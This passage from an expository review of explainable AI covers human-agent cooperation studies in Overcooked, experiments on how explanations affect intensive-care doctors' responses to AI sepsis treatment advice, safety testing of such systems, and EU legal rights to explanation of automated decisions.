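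Neural-network teammates are getting better at cooperating. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) reward an agent during training for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. The agent also learns to recognise which of many practice teams the current game resembles, and to steer play towards the patterns of the stronger teams. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, including in a 30-person study where two people cooked with one AI. It tries to solve the problem of uncooperative teammates without explaining anything to the players, and it raises the score a readable policy has to match.

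### Showing the tree and letting people change it

Fifty people aged 18 to 32 took part in the main experiment, ten in each of five groups. They played four rounds in each kitchen, and the researchers asked them to aim for their highest score in the last one. The groups differed in their teammate and in what happened between rounds:

- **Edited tree:** The player saw the tree and could change its questions, its tasks and their odds, or add branches up to a limit of 16 leaves. There was no time limit.
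- **Self-tuning tree:** The software built a model of the player from the latest games and retrained the tree with it for five minutes. It kept the new tree only if it did better in simulation, and then showed it to the player.
- **Visible tree:** The player saw the tree, which never changed.
- **Hidden tree:** The player cooked with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- **Neural network:** The player cooked with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and got no explanation.

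The table lists the better teammate in each comparison, first by each player's best round and then by the last round. A dash means the researchers report no significant difference.

| Comparison | Forced, best round | Forced, last round | Optional, best round | Optional, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network / edited tree | network (p < .001) | network (p < .01) | – | – |
| Network / self-tuning tree | network (p < .01) | – | network (p < .001) | network (p < .01) |
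| Network / visible tree | network (p < .01) | network (p < .01) | network (p < .001) | network (p < .01) |
| Network / hidden tree | network (p < .05) | network (p < .01) | network (p < .001) | network (p < .01) |
| Edited / self-tuning tree | – | – | edited (p < .05) | – |
| Edited / visible tree | – | – | edited (p < .05) | edited |
| Edited / hidden tree | – | – | edited (p < .05) | – |
| Visible / hidden tree | – | – | – | – |

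Comparing the visible tree with the hidden one is the cleanest test of explanation, because the teammate was identical and only the display differed. Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain in either kitchen. Distraction, which may have slowed the Minecraft players, can't explain this result, because players saw the tree between rounds and not while cooking.

But with ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. It would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large, only about four times in ten, and less often after correcting for the number of comparisons. The trees also had only one or two questions each, so a player could probably work out the policy by watching it for a round or two. In that case, the display came too late to teach them much.

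A player may learn something from the tree but be unable to use it. Suppose the tree shows that the agent never passes ingredients across the counter. A player who wants to make mixed soups now knows why the plan isn't working, but can only fetch everything themselves or settle for lower-scoring soups. With the editor, they can add a rule that makes the agent pass tomatoes.

Editing did help in Optional Collaboration, where the trained tree was weakest. Players who edited the tree improved significantly from the first round to the fourth (p < .01), and their best rounds beat those of the other tree groups. They did not differ significantly from players paired with the network on either measure, even though the tree they started with had scored little more than half as much as the network in training.

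The evidence for editing is weaker in the last round, when players were supposed to do their best. In that round, the edited tree significantly outperformed only the visible tree. Measuring players by their best round also favors a group that experiments. Someone who scores 150, 250, 180 and 220 has a best round of 250, while someone who scores 200 every time has a best of 200, although both average 200.

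The experiment also can't show how much the players' understanding contributed to the higher scores. They had to read the tree to change it, but the scores may have risen simply because the policy was better. A group that could ask for changes without seeing the tree would have helped separate these effects, as would a test in which new players cooked with the edited trees.

The self-tuning tree changed too, and its partners also improved over the four rounds in Optional Collaboration (p < .01), but they didn't score significantly higher than people whose tree never changed. The software had only a few short games to learn from and five minutes to retrain, so this result doesn't establish that a person has to make the changes.

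In Forced Coordination, editing brought no significant benefit, and no group improved significantly over the rounds. Average scores in the editing group fell after the first round and then rose, and several players eventually beat the best score anyone achieved with the network. The researchers compare this fall and rise to human teams, which often get worse before they get better, but with ten players and four rounds it could also be chance.

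Editing also required a skill that cooking didn't. In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more (p < .01), while video game experience made no significant difference to scores. The editor's usability ratings averaged 58 (standard deviation 28). Some people rated it good (above 75) and others poor (below 35), even though most participants were engineering students. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language, and simulating the edited policy before the next round so players can see the effect.

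The editor's main drawback was the time it took. The whole experiment lasted 71 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the researchers attribute the variation to the effort of understanding and changing the policy. That may be acceptable for a team that will work together for months, but hardly for one that works together for a single shift.

### Trust in a teammate nobody could read

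In Optional Collaboration, people trusted the neural network more than the hidden tree and the self-tuning tree (p < .05 for both), although they could read the self-tuning tree and not the network. The network also scored higher than either tree, so people placed more trust in the better teammate. They found the edited tree more fluent to work with than the self-tuning and hidden trees (p < .01 for both). In Forced Coordination, the ratings didn't differ significantly between groups, even though the network was clearly better there too.

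These results fit the idea that people judge a teammate mainly by how well the work goes. One possible exception is that the network scored far higher than the visible tree, yet the researchers report no significant difference in trust between the two groups. Seeing the tree may have led people to trust a weak teammate more than its performance justified. But the visible tree wasn't trusted significantly more than the hidden one either, and with ten people per group the pattern may be due to chance.

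### Announcing the next task

Players who read a tree between rounds have to remember it while they cook. A teammate can instead announce during the game what it is doing. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) used a large language model to let an Overcooked agent communicate with its human partner. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) took the messages directly from the agent's policy.

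That policy has two levels. At every time step, a "manager" picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "place onion in pot", and "workers" choose the moves to carry it out. People can't read how the manager reaches its choice, but every subtask has a name, so the software can turn the choice into a message such as "I want to put onion in pot". The message accurately reports the manager's choice at that moment but doesn't give a reason for it, so it is more like the short status phrases in Minecraft than like a decision tree.

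The first version showed every choice. Because the manager chooses anew at each time step, pilot users found the messages excessive and confusing. The researchers then limited them to four triggers:

- The player is standing in the agent's way.
- The agent has picked a subtask that is essential for the soup.
- The agent has travelled a set distance since the last message.
- The manager has switched to a new subtask.

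The software waited at least six seconds between messages, so a player could receive at most 14 in an 80-second round. One group of 14 people read the messages on the screen, where each stayed for four seconds, and a group of 10 heard the same words from a speech synthesiser. A control group of 14 got no messages. Everyone played four rounds in a kitchen called Counter Circuit.

People without messages scored 125.0 points on average and people with messages scored 114.2, a difference that was not significant (p = .136). If the groups were otherwise alike, the data are compatible with messages doing anything from lowering scores by about 25 points to raising them by about 4. A large benefit for players like these is therefore unlikely, but a considerable loss is still plausible. The groups also did not differ significantly in workload on the NASA-TLX, in how fluently people felt they worked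 with the agent, or in trust.

Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small. They had aimed for 30 participants because they expected effects as large as those in the Minecraft study. With groups of this size, an effect as large as the one they observed would reach significance only about three times in ten. Most participants were also experienced players. 92% rated their familiarity with games at 6 or more out of 10, so only about three people might show whether novices benefit.

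The researchers were more encouraged by how quickly people improved. Scores rose by 11.2 points per round with speech, 8.0 with text and 5.4 without messages. The researchers suggest that messages help people build a mental model even if their final scores are no higher. This difference wasn't significant either (p = .236), and it could have arisen even if messages didn't help. The groups with messages improved faster but didn't finish ahead, so they must have started behind. The messages may have distracted people in the first round until they got used to them, or these groups may have begun with weaker players by chance.

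Speech was at least harder to miss. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, and nobody in the speech group said this. Scores with text and speech were similar (p = .745), although the researchers had expected speech to interfere less with a visually demanding game. They call the performance equivalent, but a study with 24 people is too small to establish that. Speech could have been better by up to about 16 points, or text by up to about 23.

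The experiment also doesn't show whether the triggers were well chosen, because everyone who got messages got them under the same rules. The pilots are a good reason not to announce every choice, but finding out which moments matter would require comparing different rules. A message sent when the player is in the way seems more useful than one sent because the agent has walked a certain distance.

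The manager sometimes switched subtasks before the agent had finished the one it had announced, so players saw the agent do something different from what it had said. The six-second gap between messages could make this worse. If the agent announces that it will put an onion in the pot and the manager switches to fetching a dish one second later, the correction has to wait another five seconds. A player who relied on the first message and went to fetch the dish will have wasted the trip.

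People who heard the messages tended to rate the agent as less trustworthy (p = .100) and less human-like (p = .081), though neither result was significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the mismatches contributed. If so, lower trust in the announcements was reasonable. The wording may also have led people to trust the messages too much, because people tend to hear "I want to put onion in pot" as a commitment, but the manager can drop the subtask at the next time step. Developers could announce a subtask only after the manager has kept it for a second or two, but the message would arrive later. They could also make the agent finish what it has announced, which would make its messages more dependable but might lose points when the situation changes.

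## Treatment advice for sepsis in intensive care: what explanations change in doctors' decisions

A doctor who follows an AI's treatment advice often can't tell whether it was good, even afterwards, because some patients die after the best possible decision and others recover after a poor one. Several experiments have examined how explanations affect doctors' decisions about sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

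Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines recommend fluids first, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. But they leave room for judgement about each patient, and specialists with the same information choose very different doses.

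### A policy learned from hospital records

The best-known system for recommending these doses is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It is an RL agent, but it learned without treating anyone. According to Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The training works like this:

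1. The software divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and describes the patient in each block with more than 40 features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is a state.
3. An action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.
4. The reward comes at the end. It is positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if the patient died.
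5. The software estimates a Q-value for each action in each state and recommends the action with the highest one.

Researchers estimate the value of a new policy from old records, because they have no list of correct doses to check its recommendations against and can't let it treat patients just to see how many survive. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual method averages past patients' outcomes but gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received the recommended treatment throughout ten four-hour blocks, so the estimate can depend on very few people. Researchers evaluate newer systems based on neural networks in the same way, so it is hard to tell whether they are better.

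The records also leave out much of what the doctors knew. Suppose doctors gave high vasopressor doses mainly to patients who looked close to death, and many of those patients died. Software trained on records that don't show how ill the patients looked may rate high doses as harmful. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics found early sepsis models recommended nonsensical actions and systematically under-treated the sickest patients. It adds that no hospital has adopted such a treatment system.

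Explanations are supposed to help because doctors can't simply look up whether the advice is right. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reasoning, in which a doctor gets unsafe advice, reads the explanation, notices that it is flawed or does not justify the advice, and rejects the advice. This works only if doctors read the explanation and it contains something that reveals the error.

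### An explanation that added no influence

In a 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues, some of whom developed the AI Clinician, tested whether an explanation changes what doctors prescribe. The 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed patients' data on a computer and entered doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor worked through 12 cases drawn from a set of 24. They saw some cases with no advice, some with the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, some with the AI Clinician's doses, and some with those doses and an explanation.

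The explanation listed the five features in which the patient was closest to the average of the assigned group. If a patient's heart rate almost matched the average but her age was far from it, the list would favour heart rate. A doctor could learn from this why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get one dose rather than another, which depends on the Q-values.

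The researchers measured how far prescriptions moved from those for the same patients without advice. The p-values compare each condition with the condition without advice:

| What doctors saw | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = .872) | 0.04 (p = .201) |
| AI doses | 90 (p = .002) | 0.05 (p = .010) |
| AI doses and explanation | 85 (p = .007) | 0.05 (p = .002) |

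The AI's doses influenced doctors, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, and the times did not differ significantly across the four conditions. Doctors who rated the explanation more useful did not prescribe closer to the AI's doses, a mismatch between opinion and effect that also appeared in the Ms. Pac-Man study of agents' goals. The average rating was low, at about 2 out of 5.

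The measure counts a change of 50 ml in either direction as 50 ml, so a doctor who moved away from the AI's dose would seem just as influenced as one who moved towards it. And since nobody knows the right doses, the experiment can show what influences doctors' decisions but not whether an explanation improves treatment.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The doses alone may have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, or the explanation may have been too basic. Doctors may also have decided early on whether to use the explanations and then stopped considering them case by case. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. This is a dilemma for developers because an AI that finds patterns doctors have missed may have to give reasons that doctors find implausible.

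### Where doctors looked when the advice was dangerous

After its computer-based study, the same group ran one in a simulated hospital room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses. A large screen then showed them an AI's recommendation, and they could change their prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerous because they gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs.

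The researchers invented all the recommendations, so the experiment did not test the AI Clinician itself. They also wrote four explanations of kinds that developers could produce for a real RL system:

- a sentence on how much higher the Q-value of the recommended dose was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five features that mattered most
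- the three past patients who had most influenced the training

All four explanations appeared at once, around the recommendation. The 2024 paper covers the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could track reliably. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 for safe advice (p = .002). Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals (77 to 111 and 59 to 90).

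So there is no clear evidence that doctors turned to the explanations more when the advice was unsafe and they most needed a reason to reject it. They looked at the explanations a quarter more often with unsafe advice, but this could be chance. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with 19 doctors, was too small to rule out a real effect.

Reading the explanations more would hardly have helped doctors spot the dangerous doses, because the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. If a real system made a mistake, its explanation might show a visible flaw, such as strong reliance on a faulty blood-pressure reading. The study therefore provides some evidence about where doctors look, but little about whether a faithful explanation would help them catch an error.

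Doctors blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin (23.7 against 12.0 times per minute, p = .002). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been paying closer attention to the patient's data than to the AI. Of the four explanations, the one showing three past patients received the lowest usefulness rating (1.4 out of 4) but drew the most looks relative to its size, possibly because it involved more reading.

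### How often doctors stopped unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the second paper on the simulation, covers all 38 doctors and 228 cases. After seeing each recommendation, doctors said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to administer it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones (p < .0001).

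The paper's abstract gives a higher figure: 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. This figure includes cases in which the doctor did not stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The colleague would probably have rejected it, but none gave an opinion in the experiment.

Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. The main difference was that junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%, p < .0001). Including these requests, junior doctors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 91%. Unsafe advice also made doctors as a whole more likely to want a second opinion, from 40% of cases before seeing any advice to 57% after seeing unsafe advice (p = .016).

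Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the dangerous recommendation. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, but it shows that a colleague who is confident in a system can talk a doctor out of a correct judgement.

The doctors' results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the explanations helped, hurt or made no difference, because every recommendation came with explanations and no group saw only the doses. The doctors also had two advantages that they might lack in practice. They had settled on their own doses before they saw the AI's, which gave them a comparison, and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. Festor and colleagues note that this could have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors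 stopped.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors would have stopped also matter. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was dangerous. If a real system gave dangerous advice only once in 100 cases and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every dangerous one they stopped.

Festor and colleagues call a related problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors would not have chosen. Doctors who reject all unusual advice avoid the AI's strange errors but gain nothing from it, while those who accept such advice because the AI does better on average will sometimes harm a patient. Doctors therefore need a way to tell a new insight from a mistake, and explanations have not yet been shown to provide one.

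### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Acceptance rates can hide how doctors use advice. In a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients from real records. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and chose cases where its recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with a recommendation alone. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a chart of the features that had determined the patient's group. For the fourth, it came with a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had used each.

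Here too, the explanation improved clinicians' opinions of the advice without visibly changing their decisions. When shown the AI's recommendation, they made the same choice about 42% of the time, with or without a feature chart. When they hadn't seen the recommendation, their choices matched it 33% of the time, a difference of about two decisions out of the 24 in each condition. They rated the AI as more useful with the chart than without it, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (p = .018), and felt that it did more for their confidence (1.08 points, p < .001).

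From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of handling the advice:

- **Ignoring it.** Seven clinicians never let it affect a decision. Some still became less sure of themselves when the AI disagreed.
- **Negotiating.** Twelve accepted parts of a recommendation, for instance the fluids but not the vasopressor, or the drug but not the dose or the timing.
- **Considering it as a whole.** Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it completely, mostly depending on how certain they already were.
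- **Trusting it.** Two followed at least part of every recommendation.

Negotiation was the most common approach, and a simple count of agreement would not capture it. One clinician planned to start vasopressors as the AI recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give fluids too. The negotiators also rated the AI as more useful than the others did (4.6 against 2.8 out of 7). But picking out the credible parts of a recommendation could produce a mixture of the doctor's plan and the AI's that is worse than either, and the study had no standard for judging such mixtures.

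Clinicians also found cases about one point harder, on a seven-point scale, with the chart of alternative treatments than without AI (p = .003). One clinician assumed a recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, saw that the explanation listed a blood test instead, and spent "a little bit more mental energy" guessing at the reasoning. But the charts always came last, so tiredness or the order of the conditions may explain some of the difference.

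Some objections were to the policy itself rather than to the lack of an explanation. The AI's third fluid level was only 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The level was this low because the software set the levels to occur about equally often in the records, and patients received little fluid in most four-hour blocks. An explanation might have shown where the dose came from, but it would not have made the dose useful.

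### From second opinions to reasoning cues

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that AI advice often fails because developers treat it as a second opinion. Doctors may already have a plan by the time they see the recommendation, and evaluating another one is extra work. They may find reasoning cues more useful. These are separate pieces of information that can influence doctors' thinking as they work towards a decision. A cue could be an unusual feature of the case, what other doctors did for similar patients, or a suggested plan.

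The researchers designed eight types of cue and built them into several displays. In one, a physician could select a plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would later need an additional drug. The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the data, and others led them to consider alternatives or settle on a plan. Physicians valued cues that concerned the right part of the decision, suited their current goals and added to what they already knew.

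On this view, an explanation can be useful even if the doctor rejects the recommendation. A chart that highlights falling urine output may remind a doctor to examine the patient's kidneys, whatever dose the AI proposes. This view is sensible and may explain how the negotiators in the earlier study behaved. But the evidence comes from what physicians said while deciding, and the eye-tracking paper warns that thinking aloud can change how people approach a task. The study did not show that the cues led to better treatment.

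A larger experiment, published later in 2026, measured the quality of decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 228 US critical-care physicians, run from October to early December 2025. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment for six complex cases, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating. The ratings are only a substitute for knowing what would have saved the patient, but they allowed a comparison that the earlier sepsis studies lacked.

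The researchers trained this system's neural network to reconstruct damaged patient records, which taught it to recognise similar patients. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 most similar moments in the records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment after which the smallest share of patients died in hospital. Suppose 40 of the 100 received fluids and 8 of them died (20%), while 25 received a vasopressor and 4 died (16%). The software would recommend the vasopressor. The system was not trained with reinforcement learning and does not plan a sequence of treatments as an RL agent does, but it shares the problem that the doctors who chose those treatments may have known things that are not in the records.

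Each physician received one of three types of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment:** the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death
- **Options to Consider:** the two or three treatments with the lowest estimated risk
- **Options to Avoid:** the one to three treatments with the highest estimated risk

They treated four to six cases and had no advice for one of them, chosen at random.

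| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid (p = .002). The researchers had expected the opposite, because a less prescriptive format leaves more of the reasoning to the physician. But no type of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, at about nine percentage points better than no advice (p = .077).

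The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% doesn't measure how much the advice helped, because unaided physicians already did much better than the AI on these cases. The advice did affect physicians' choices, though. Those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. If they had followed the advice in a random 26.8% of cases and otherwise decided as unaided physicians do, about 43% of their choices would have been optimal. They did better than this, which suggests that they used the advice in some other way.

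Physicians often chose a treatment next to the recommended one, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". Such a treatment matched the advice on either fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. When the advice was good, physicians chose these neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%, p = .003). When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%, p = .09), and these treatments were then far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

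This resembles the negotiation in the think-aloud study, but here there is some evidence, from only six cases, that it helped. If the panel's favourite treatment was next to the AI's poor recommendation, a physician who moved only part of the way towards the AI could choose that treatment without noticing the error. With different cases, the same habit might lead physicians away from the best treatment. The physicians also adopted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones, which suggests that their trust was not well calibrated.

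The other two formats had clearer drawbacks. Options to Consider drew physicians towards the listed treatments, good or bad. Options to Avoid sometimes discouraged them from choosing a good treatment. When the warnings were poor, physicians chose the treatments named in them 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice (p = .015).

The researchers suspect that a single recommendation was easier to take in and left physicians more attention for the patient. Some comments support this. Seven physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Six complained of confusing or conflicting alternatives, and five of them had seen Options to Consider. But these are few of the 158 people who left comments, and the researchers did not measure mental effort. They suggest showing the recommendation first and letting physicians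 ask for more, which resembles showing only the active path of a decision tree.

The experiment compared ways of giving advice and did not test the effect of adding reasons. It is still relevant to explanation, because showing several options lets doctors see more of what a system has calculated, and in this case the extra information did not help. The experiment also used hard cases. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a small exercise in which five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine sepsis treatment but more open to it for complicated decisions. The system in the experiment seems least reliable for such decisions. In records of 6,928 patients, following its advice had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions overall, but not for patients with many abnormal results.

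### Safety tests and trials as grounds for trust

If explanations don't help doctors recognise bad advice, developers could concentrate on making bad advice rarer and proving that they have done so. Engineers take this approach with aircraft and other dangerous machines. Passengers trust a plane because people have tested it, without needing its autopilot to explain each turn. Some of the AI Clinician's developers applied this approach to their own system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

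They first defined four decisions that would probably be dangerous and counted how often the doctors in the records had made them. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 times |
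| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 times |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 times |
| Normal blood pressure, much fluid already given, high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 times |

The original AI Clinician recommended these dangerous decisions less often than doctors made them in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not significant. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. In the records, doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original system would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

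A safety test like this has advantages over an explanation. Developers can run it before any patient is at risk, repeat it after every change to the policy, and correct the problems they find. It also takes none of the doctor's time at the bedside. But the retrained system would still have made nearly 19,000 recommendations that its developers had defined as dangerous, so doctors would have to keep watching for them.

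It is also unclear how many of those decisions were dangerous. Doctors left low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, and this was more common in patients who were less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the rule counts some good decisions as dangerous. Safety rules are easier to agree on than the best dose, but the records still leave out the doctors' reasons. The researchers call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

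A clinical trial would provide stronger evidence, because it can show whether patients do better when their doctors have the system. A system that performs well on past data can still make outcomes worse in use, as happened with a kidney injury alert system cited in the 2025 simulation paper. Doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment also rated evidence from randomised trials as more important to their use of an AI than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5, p = .011).

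It will be some time before there is evidence that the AI Clinician's advice saves lives. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive-care units, intended to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. The study is a step towards a trial but can't itself provide that evidence. Researchers often get stuck at this stage. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) notes that they may need some sign of clinical benefit to justify testing a system in practice, but such data are usually unavailable early on.

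A trial would also test the doctors together with the AI. If most of them ignored the advice, the trial might find no benefit even if the advice was good. If they adapted the advice, the result would partly reflect their own judgement. In the experiment with 228 physicians, the AI alone would have looked much worse than physicians who used it.

Trials and safety tests are better grounds than explanations for deciding whether a hospital should use a system, because they show how well it performs on average, which an explanation of a single recommendation cannot do. But the doctor at the bedside, who may be legally accountable for the decision, has to judge whether the advice suits a particular patient. Even if a trial showed that the system reduced deaths from 20% to 17%, its advice could still be wrong for a patient whose weak heart can't cope with more fluid. In the think-aloud study, participants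 agreed that good evidence would make them more willing to use the AI but would not replace their judgement of the individual case.

To make that judgement, they wanted information the AI did not have. Eleven of the 24 clinicians mentioned examining the patient next, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by looking at the heart with ultrasound. A list of the features that influenced the recommendation doesn't show what information the system lacked. An explanation that included this might be more useful, because a doctor could see that the AI had recommended fluid without the ultrasound result. None of these experiments tested that kind of explanation.

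## The legal duty to explain an automated decision, and what it asks of a learned policy

A doctor who follows an AI's advice may later have to justify the treatment to a hospital or a court. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, associate accountability with being called to account in this way. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites Mulgan's view that accountability entails responsibility but, unlike responsibility, requires explanations and can't be shared. Different teams may build a self-driving car's perception, planning and control software, so it may be unclear which of them has to explain an accident.

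Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describes such an accident, which the International Telecommunication Union uses as a thought experiment. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. To hold someone accountable, her family would need:

- **A record** of what the car's sensors detected and what the car did.
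- **A reason** why it didn't stop in time.
- **Someone who must answer for it**, such as the manufacturer or the operator.
- **A remedy**, such as compensation and a correction of the fault.

An explanation can supply the reason, but investigators still need the record to check whether the explanation is true. An explanation may also help them find who should answer for the accident, for instance by tracing it to a reward that penalised hard braking too heavily, but only a law or a contract can oblige the people who chose that reward to answer for it. An explanation isn't a remedy either, although the family could hardly argue for one without knowing what went wrong.

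### A phone contract for €10 a month

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what a legally adequate explanation must contain. The case concerned credit scoring, not reinforcement learning. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

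The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the company's information also showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

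In 2019, another Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had told her nothing more. She challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

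Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Here is an invented formula that is much simpler than a real one:

score = 500 + 20 × years at current address + 2 × age

Suppose the customer is 30, has lived at her address for one year and needs 600 points. Her score is 500 + 20 + 60 = 580. She would not learn the pass mark or the values the company used for her from the formula alone. A more useful explanation would be "You were 20 points short. With one more year at your address, you would have passed." The Court suggested that this kind of counterfactual, which shows how far different data would have changed the result, could be sufficient.

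The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company had described to the customer, the company has to explain the difference. A post-hoc explanation from a surrogate model might therefore be inadequate if the surrogate and the real system give different results for the person asking.

The person affected by a decision has a harder time checking whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that the customer could verify the result. The Court of Justice confirmed that the customer may check the accuracy of her own data, but noted that companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. A regulator or a court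 may have to do the rest of the checking for her.

When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret.

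The ruling interpreted the law, but the Vienna court still had to apply it to the dispute. More than five years after the customer first won in court, her right to an explanation was clearer, but she had not yet received a remedy.

### Four articles of the AI Act

The GDPR gives people a right to ask about a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring and some kinds of worker management, and systems that are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Four of its articles bear on accountability:

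| Article | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events throughout its lifetime | A record |
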